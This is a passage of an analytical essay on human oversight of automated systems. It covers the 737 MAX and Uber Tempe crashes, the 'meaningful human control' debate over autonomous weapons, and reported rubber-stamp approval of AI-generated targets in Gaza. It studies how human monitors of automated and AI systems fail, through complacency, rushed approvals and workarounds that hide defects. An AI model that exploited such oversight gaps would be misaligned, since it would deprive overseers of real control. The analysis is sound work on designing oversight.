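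The assumption was also doubtful because Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause this. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without also having to interpret a shaking control column and conflicting instruments. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticised this omission. Boeing had rated the failure "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond promptly. That rating determined how strict the requirements were for the design, the procedures and the training. A higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have identified significant problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion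 Air crash* (2019).

Process plants can make a similar error when they assume that a fault does not affect the operator's reliability. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor caused the nose to pitch down and also set off alerts that made it hard for pilots to see why. A pilot who could reliably handle the pitch-down alone in four seconds might not manage in forty seconds when also dealing with the alerts.

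Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an unfinished FAA review that found Boeing had complied with every certification requirement but implied that its assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty. The NTSB pointed out that the FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

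Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing, the airline and the pilots had all contributed to the Lion Air crash (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The captain had kept the aircraft level by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then handed control to his first officer without telling him this was needed, and the first officer, whose training records noted trouble handling the aircraft, trimmed too little. But neither pilot could have known that MCAS was the cause, because the manuals and training did not mention it. The investigators said this omission had made it harder for crews to respond (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

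The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers relying on a pilot's immediate response to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it, and that regulators should develop tested methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond. It also called for aircraft to help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts appear together, and noted that the crew of Air France 447 had faced a similar problem.

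Congress turned part of this into law in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the 737 MAX by the deadline, and Congress exempted designs whose makers had applied for certification before the Act. Congress instead required all 737 MAX aircraft to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning. Existing aircraft must have both within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version. These changes address the fault that caused the crashes, but they do less than the original rule to help a crew facing a different combination of alerts.

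### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US safety board's 2019 report used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

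| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changed this to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It identified a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around it, and began a one-second delay |
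| 0.2 | The delay ended; the car began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked less than a second later. The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also had not designed the system to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

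Uber had added the one-second delay because false detections could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to confirm the danger, or the driver time to act. The car travelled about 20 metres in that second. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the system only slowed the car gradually and alerted the driver. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The design therefore depended heavily on the driver in an emergency, but the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

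Vasquez was looking away from the road for most of those last seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had looked down to check work messages on another device. The safety board concluded that her phone had distracted her and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

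Several of Uber's decisions had made inattention more likely or harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The company had no dedicated safety manager for the test programme and no adequate way to deal with automation complacency. The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs.

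### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the wrong person for accidents like these. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator, who may have had very little control over what happened, can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

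The criminal cases after Tempe followed this pattern. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $1.8 billion of that was compensation for its airline customers. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, accusing him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

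The French courts took much longer to decide about Air France 447. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019. Victims' families kept pursuing it, and in 2023 a trial court acquitted both companies, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeal court overturned the acquittals and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal to France's highest court.

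Only Vasquez's case therefore matches Elish's prediction about who bears the legal penalty. The comparison is uneven, though, because all the pilots died and could not be prosecuted. Elish was also writing about moral blame, and the pilots received much of that. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the official crash report's focus on the crew with the wider chain of causes in the appeal judgment. The head of the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots. After the 737 MAX crashes, the president of American Airlines' pilots' union told Congress that it was presumptuous to claim US-trained pilots would have avoided them.

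The person blamed did not always have the least control. Vasquez could have prevented or softened the collision by watching the road and braking, whereas the Lion Air pilots were struggling against software that nobody had told them about. But she had no say in the car's delay before braking, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to make her work alone.

Operators also have duties, and some neglect them. Uber forbade its drivers to use their phones, and other road users had never agreed to take part in the test. A driver who accepts the job of protecting them can reasonably be expected to watch the road. This is a good reason not to excuse Vasquez entirely, but it doesn't explain why the law should hold only her responsible. Uber could predict that some drivers would lose attention, and it controlled the cameras, staffing and software that could have compensated. Blaming the company need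 not reduce the blame on the driver. Convicting the driver may also deter less than it seems to, since telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their errors in the experiment by Mosier and her colleagues.

### Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Millions of ordinary drivers now do a version of Vasquez's job without being paid or trained for it. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise them constantly. Estimates of the share of new US cars with these systems by 2022 range from about 46 to 85 percent (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*).

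Their review draws on interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with 103 people who used Autopilot or Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. These drivers could easily defeat or misunderstand the check for hands on the wheel, which doesn't detect whether a driver is looking at the road. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits.

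In another set of interviews, 26 professional safety drivers described braking or steering before the software made an expected mistake, taking over early, and relying on tips from colleagues. These habits probably prevented some crashes, but Mukherjee and colleagues cite a warning from Jack Stilgoe, a British researcher on technology policy, that such workarounds can hide defects from manufacturers and regulators. A test that counts only crashes could make the software look safer than it is, because it leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented. Interviews can reveal these habits, but not how common they are or how many crashes they prevent.

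More information doesn't always help the driver either. One study in the review found that very specific explanations of a car's actions could reveal its errors and make people more anxious without making them feel safer. Some anxiety may be appropriate when the car is making mistakes, so the study doesn't show that hiding those mistakes would be better.

The evidence is clearer for arrangements in which the machine backs up the person. A 2017 study found that automatic emergency braking combined with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about 50 percent and those causing injury by 56 percent. The driver still drives and stays in practice, and the machine intervenes only when the driver seems to have missed something. In a Level 2 system, the machine does the continuous work and the person handles the rare emergency, so the braking results provide little support for claims that Level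 2 supervision is safe.

Responsibility for crashes remains unsettled. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the law encourages people to blame drivers even when they had little chance of preventing the crash. They judge the arrangement partly by whether someone can properly answer for the outcome, a test from the philosophy of meaningful human control. They cite a proposal by the legal scholars Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ronen Perl to treat the person in the driver's seat as a "supervisor", a separate legal role. The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the car gave adequate alerts and data about its own condition and the road. Under this rule, a driver who ignored a clear warning could still be liable, but a manufacturer could not rely on a warning that arrived 0.2 seconds before impact.

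## What "meaningful human control" was taken to mean, 2012 to 2021

Governments and campaigners worried that a person could be held responsible for an attack they had little chance of preventing if a weapon could find and attack targets by itself. The law may treat drivers the same way after a crash. From 2013 many of them called for "meaningful human control", but they meant quite different things by it. Some wanted a person to decide on every attack. Others thought it enough for a trained commander to switch on a well-tested weapon in a suitable place.

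### The US directive of 2012

The United States had a policy on autonomous weapons before the phrase "meaningful human control" existed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive to the armed forces, requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It doesn't specify a level, but it requires realistic testing, training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack in the time its operators intended, or else stop or prompt them for further instructions. The 2023 revision of the directive kept the wording about appropriate judgment.

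How closely a weapon is reviewed depends on what it does without a person. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, go through the ordinary approval process. Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, but they may not select people as targets. Autonomous weapons may also use non-lethal methods, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needs the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before deployment. In an emergency, the deputy secretary can waive most of these requirements, but not the legal review.

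The directive therefore permanently rules out very few weapons, and mainly requires senior officials to sign off on the unusual ones.

### Control over individual attacks

Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in response to statements by its own government. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence had said it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires on them without human approval. The Ministry added that such an attack could be entirely legal.

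Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the minister's promise was too weak, because somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters. It listed three requirements for meaningful control. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission's aim and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

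The group also wanted this control over each individual attack. It explained why in a 2016 paper for diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty through which states discuss autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. These duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who Article 36 says must be people. A machine programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle isn't applying the law when it fires. The commander applies the law by judging beforehand what the machine will do. If a single "attack" could cover a region for a month, one judgement would formally satisfy the law while giving civilians much less protection.

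By 2016 Article 36 had expanded its requirements into four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability, which extends to the people who produce the weapon and supply the information

The information element has a consequence for time and area. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates alone for longer or over a larger area is less predictable, and Article 36 concludes that people have less control over it. Suppose a commander finds no civilians on a stretch of road and launches a weapon to search it. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that none has arrived after *t* minutes is

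*P = e<sup>−t/10</sup>*

That is 90 percent after one minute, 37 percent after ten, and about 0.25 percent after an hour. Far fewer vehicles might arrive in open sea, and Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land.

The elements left room for automation. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, allowed that another machine might make the timely intervention when a weapon acts too fast for people. The paper also recommended that weapons degrade gracefully when they malfunction, to prevent a catastrophic failure. Bainbridge had warned against graceful degradation in 1983 because operators may not notice a gradual decline. A weapon can meet both concerns only if it fails safely and makes the failure obvious.

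### The control soldiers already have

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to stop the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that hardly any weapon in history had met this standard. People have attacked targets they could not fully observe since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not call back the rocks they threw. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still considered the pilot in control, because the pilot uses that information and knowledge of the weapon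 and the situation to judge whether to fire.

They contrasted the pilot with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. That person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. From such comparisons they derived three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators are properly trained.

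This account fits existing practice well, partly because Horowitz and Scharre based it on that practice. They thought states would never adopt a definition that excluded weapons already in uncontroversial use. They were probably right about the states, but widespread use doesn't prove that people control a weapon well. For example, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, when the system had been in service for about two decades.

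In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof worried that too strict a standard could lead to more deaths. A guided missile may give its user less control after launch than a bomber gives its crew, but it may also be more accurate and kill fewer civilians. She proposed that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions act as a floor, so that states would reject any definition of control that increased the danger to soldiers and civilians. Her proposal assumes that somebody can tell in advance which weapon will do less harm, which is difficult when a weapon behaves unpredictably.

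The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put more weight on limiting the weapon's use. Crootof quotes its 2016 call for strict constraints on the task, the targets, the environment, and the area and time of operation, together with human oversight and the ability to switch the weapon off. In May 2021 the ICRC went further and recommended new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict, and would restrict the rest. Limits on use are easier to check than an operator's state of mind, because an inspector could find out whether a weapon shuts down after twenty minutes but would find it much harder to establish whether the person who launched it had thought carefully.

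### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum with Harvard's law clinic, argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee human control over individual attacks. It gave three main reasons. Machines can't understand the value of a life, so letting them decide to take one violates human dignity. They would also struggle to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and to tell fighters from civilians, which can depend on tone of voice or body language. If such a weapon killed unlawfully, there might be nobody to hold criminally liable, because the commander would not have chosen the target or been able to prevent the attack.

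Only the second reason could weaken as machines improve. The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so people who hold it aren't swayed by technical progress. Someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths could reasonably accept that machine.

Human Rights Watch expected a requirement of meaningful control to ensure that someone could be punished. Crootof disagreed because a trained officer might make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that then did something nobody expected. It would be clear who had been in charge, but serious war crimes generally require wilful conduct, and nobody would have acted wilfully. She proposed a separate system of "war torts", under which states would compensate victims. Human Rights Watch also wanted commanders to be liable for using a weapon without meaningful control, whatever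 the outcome, but that would not cover cases where the commander had such control and the weapon failed anyway.

Human Rights Watch also cited earlier treaties as precedents. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation. States banned biological and chemical weapons partly because nobody can control where they spread. These precedents show that lack of control can be a reason to ban a weapon, but they don't settle how to treat one that can at least distinguish a radar from a lorry.

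### Tracking and tracing

By this time several groups had published lists of requirements, but none had a theory of why those requirements amounted to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took their theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A person whose phobia prevents them from going outside to help someone fails the first condition, because even a strong reason doesn't change what they do. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapted both conditions accordingly.

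They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They define this by what would happen if things were different, following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander doesn't want to attack if children are present. The weapon tracks this reason only if both of the following hold:

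- If children were present, the system would detect them and hold its fire.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

A weapon does not meet the first requirement if it has never fired on children only because none have been nearby. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the program had learned to detect the snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system may therefore do well in a test only because the test resembles its training.

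Tracking doesn't require a person to be nearby or to approve each action, and it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what the commander wants, it is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. It is useful to separate who controls a weapon from whether they are using it well.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as it does for a drunk driver who was too impaired to avoid a crash but chose to drink before driving. The same person has to meet both parts. If programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but leave responsibility to commanders, while commanders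 accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The Patriot came close to this in 2003, because its testers understood its weaknesses much better than its crews did.

The theory explains why a person who merely presses a button isn't in control, and why training and design matter as well as the moment of firing. It is much less helpful as a test, because it doesn't specify whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet described general properties that engineers could build into a system to meet the two conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents, adds that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. For example, a weapon might follow its operator's immediate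 instructions exactly and still defeat the purpose of the campaign.

### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how armed forces select targets, objected that much of this debate imagined one person facing one machine. Military targeting already spreads control over many people and stages. Horowitz and Scharre describe a planned air strike in which lawyers, staff and commanders choose and approve the target. The pilot who flies the mission does not choose the target and may depend on sensors and computers to find it. Such a strike might seem to lack meaningful control if judged only by what the pilot knows, although many people have examined the target.

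Her objection raises the question of whether good planning could replace a decision at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the scholar Mark Roorda's view that it can. Roorda argues that if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to do what they intend, and will be responsible if they use it elsewhere. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for a ban, and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell insisted that a person must decide close to the time of each attack.

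Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can control something from far away and well in advance. But they doubted existing procedures would be enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's abilities, the likely presence of civilians, the risk of enemy tampering and whether staff could switch the weapon off in time. A busy commander may not understand all this, even with an official duty to do so. Spreading control among several people can also make errors harder to catch. On the Vincennes in 1988, several people each had part of the evidence that an approaching aircraft was an airliner, but the captain still fired.

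In 2021 the Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed that the necessary control should vary with the weapon and its use. They wanted people to fulfil three roles in every case: preventing harm when the weapon malfunctions, being answerable under criminal law, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They adapted a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

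| Level | Who selects and attacks the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks unless a person vetoes it |
| 5 | A program does both, within a mission that people set beforehand |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions, depending on the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works. They might accept level 3 for targets that planners had already chosen, since the operator would only have to confirm that nothing had changed. Level 4 might be acceptable for defence against missiles and shells. Amoroso and Tamburrini rejected level 5 unless the area and time were so small that a person had in effect chosen the target.

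This avoids applying one rule to both a missile shield and an armed drone over a city. The default also requires whoever wants less control to make the case for it. But states must agree on every exception, and they had not agreed even on the general requirement. The levels also describe only who acts, so a careless approval and a careful one are both level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to address this by separately requiring training and systems that explain their choices.

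### Four test cases

Four examples show where the accounts differ. The first is a sea mine that a navy anchors and leaves for months. The second is a ship's gun in automatic mode, which shoots at incoming missiles while the crew watches. The third is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one spends an hour searching for an enemy radar. In the fourth, an officer approves 100 targets in an hour from a software-generated list. Most entries in the table are inferences from the wording of each account.

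| Account | Sea mine | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Outside the directive | Allowed | Needs senior approval | Ordinary approval process |
| Article 36 | Very doubtful | Possible within tight limits | Doubtful | Not enough if it is a reflex |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Depends on knowledge of local shipping | Meaningful control | Depends on knowledge of the area | Depends on the information behind each approval |
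| Human Rights Watch | Control ends once the mine is laid | Unclear | Prohibited | Unclear |
| ICRC | Needs limits on place and time | Allowed within limits | Allowed within strict limits | Depends on the quality of oversight |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails where civilian ships pass | Passes if reliable and well understood | Fails if circumstances change | May fail tracing |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Excluded | Allowed with a veto | A person must choose the target | Allowed only for targets already planned |

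The sea mine is the oldest of these weapons and gives its users the least control after they deploy it. A simple contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whether the ship is a warship or a ferry. States recognised the problem in 1907, when a Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. An anchored mine at least stays where its users put it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a limited machine by controlling its surroundings, as when a city gives automated cars their own lanes. By that reasoning, an anchored mine could be under meaningful control in waters that a navy has closed and patrols, but not in a shipping lane. The US directive excludes mines, so it doesn't address this question.

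The ship's gun causes the least disagreement, although nobody approves its individual shots. At least 30 countries had automatic defences of this kind by 2015, according to Horowitz and Scharre. The crew understands what the gun will fire at, decides when to switch it on, and can switch it off. The gun would still fail ICRAC's standard, because an incoming missile leaves no time to deliberate, and Crootof objected that enforcing it could expose crews to needless danger. Human Rights Watch demanded control over individual attacks, which would exclude the gun if each burst of fire counts as an attack, but not if switching it on does. Even a gun limited to missiles could kill people, since it can misidentify an aircraft as a missile.

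The accounts disagree most about the loitering munition. Suppose the commander knows an enemy radar is in the area and has checked that no civilians are near it. Horowitz and Scharre could accept the launch, and they don't require the ability to call a weapon back. But half an hour later the enemy moves the radar next to a school. The commander now has a strong reason not to attack, but the munition responds only to radar signals and dives anyway. This fails the tracking condition for the same reason the wolf program did. Article 36 holds that a machine can't set its own military objective, so whether it could accept the launch depends largely on whether "any enemy radar in this area during the next hour" is specific enough to be an objective a person has chosen. Most of the accounts could accept a munition that searched one known site for one minute.

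The officer is in the loop by the usual definition and has an average of 36 seconds for each target. Under the US directive, a weapon that attacks only the targets the officer selects is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval, although the general requirement of appropriate judgment still applies. Whether 36 seconds is enough depends on how thoroughly the targets were examined beforehand. If analysts have spent days on each one, the officer may only have to check that nothing has changed, in line with Ekelhof's objection. If software generated the list that morning and nobody else has examined it, the officer is the only check. Repetition would make the officer's task harder. In Anthropic's test of its programming agent, people became less likely to reject a dangerous command as they handled more requests.

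The crew of the ship's gun does not approve individual shots, but it may have more control than the officer, who may know very little about the 100 targets beyond what the software displays.

### Whether "meaningful" was empty

The disagreement led critics to suspect that the word "meaningful" meant nothing. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that seemed to resolve problems without doing so. They proposed a definition, but in an April 2015 statement to diplomats, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, left open whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS 2015). Several states called the concept vague and subjective. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* lists Ekelhof among the writers who still considered it vague and contested in law.

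Crootof showed that states could sincerely support "meaningful human control" while meaning very different things by it. One might require a person to approve every action, another might require only that a person be able to veto it, and a third might claim that writing the software was enough.

Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states defined them. It had offered "meaningful human control" to start a negotiation, and complained that critics were fixating on the adjective. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". It also argued that the phrase moved discussion away from speculation about future technology and let people without technical knowledge take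 part.

Crootof agreed that vagueness could help. States often accept a broad principle first and argue about its content later, and a flexible rule can adapt to weapons not yet invented. But her own example, antipersonnel mines, shows that a general principle can fail to settle a dispute. Campaigners argued that the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons covered these mines, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which deactivate themselves, were not necessarily unlawful. The states that wanted a ban then negotiated a treaty that named the weapon.

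Some evidence suggests that the phrase helped get states to discuss human control. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine that did so at the first CCW expert meeting in 2014, and at least 27 at the second in 2015. Other causes, such as growing interest in AI, may explain part of the increase. The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment". Israel argued that people already exercise this judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon, so no new requirement was needed. Human Rights Watch thought "control" was more likely than "judgment" to mean that someone could reverse a machine's decision.

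Calling the phrase "meaningful human control" empty goes too far, because nearly everyone agreed that it excluded a weapon with no human control and a person who fires whenever a light comes on. For other cases, it left almost everything to later negotiation. That is acceptable in an opening proposal, but a commander deciding whether to launch a loitering munition couldn't use it as a rule.

### The guiding principles of 2019

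In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that CCW states negotiate a legally binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, which are selecting and attacking targets. Several major military powers, including the United States, resisted such a treaty, and CCW decisions require consensus. In November 2019 the CCW's members instead endorsed eleven guiding principles that are not legally binding.

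The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. This responsibility applies throughout a weapon's life. Under another principle, "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages and should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. Its quality and extent depend on factors such as the setting and the weapon's capabilities. Other principles cover legal reviews, the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and the need to avoid treating machines as if they were human.

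The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the principles. They mention a responsible chain of human command and control, but set no minimum level of human control for an individual attack. A state that wanted a person to approve every target could accept this text, and so could one that relied mainly on design and testing. All four of the test cases could arguably comply. The principles reflect Ekelhof's point that control extends over many stages well, but not Article 36's demand for control over each attack.

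The CCW's expert group later turned to the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues want to move further from the original phrase, and in 2026 proposed "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" assumes a person micromanaging machines with little autonomy, which becomes unrealistic as the machines do more for themselves. An earlier paper, *Meaningful human command* (2023), asked whether a weapon that chooses its own actions could remain under command if not under control, and looked for an answer in directives that people draw up before deployment. Under either version, the officer with 100 targets might set conditions for all of them in advance instead of approving each one. This would remove the rushed approvals, but a person would no longer look at each target.

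## People approving machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, less time than the officer in the invented example, who had 100 targets to approve in an hour. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used software to produce targets much faster than their staff could have alone, while people still approved the attacks. Those people were in the loop by the usual definition, but how much they controlled depends on what they checked, and most of the evidence about that comes from anonymous officials.

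### From sensor data to a strike

Armed forces call the series of steps that ends in an attack the "kill chain". The details vary, but with targeting software it runs roughly like this:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and phone surveillance collect data.
2. Software picks out objects or people of interest, such as a vehicle in drone footage or a phone that often contacts known militants.
3. The software combines these detections with older records into a proposed target, with a location and a reason to attack it.
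4. It ranks the proposals and may suggest a weapon for each.
5. People review the proposal. An analyst checks that the target is what the record claims, a lawyer considers whether the attack is lawful, and someone estimates how many civilians it could kill.
6. A commander approves the attack and a crew launches the weapon.

Reviewers at the fifth step mostly see a summary of the earlier steps. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters will assess the attack on that basis. If the building is now something else, the attack may be unlawful even if the legal reasoning is sound. Somebody therefore has to compare the proposal with evidence from outside the record, such as a new satellite picture.

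A fixed target such as a barracks can stay on a list for years, which gives reviewers plenty of time to check it but lets the record go out of date. Data about a moving target such as a lorry is fresh, but reviewers may have only minutes to look at it.

### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets. They described Lavender as a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Four of the officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

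According to the officers, Lavender began as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For junior suspects, the only required check on identity was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each check, did dozens a day, and thought he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

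The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, B., describing his own work, although the others also described very little checking. Lack of time seems to have been only part of the reason, because 60 checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, and an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. B. may have had other duties, but he also said that officers had checked more at first and stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. Automation complacency develops in much the same way. If the officers' account is accurate, the army made this reduced checking a procedure.

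If the 90 percent figure held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 33,300 correctly and 3,700 wrongly. That is impressive for a detector, because Gaza had some 2.3 million residents and the false alarms would have included only about 0.16 percent of those who were not militants. But checking the target's sex could have saved only the women among the 3,700 people wrongly marked.

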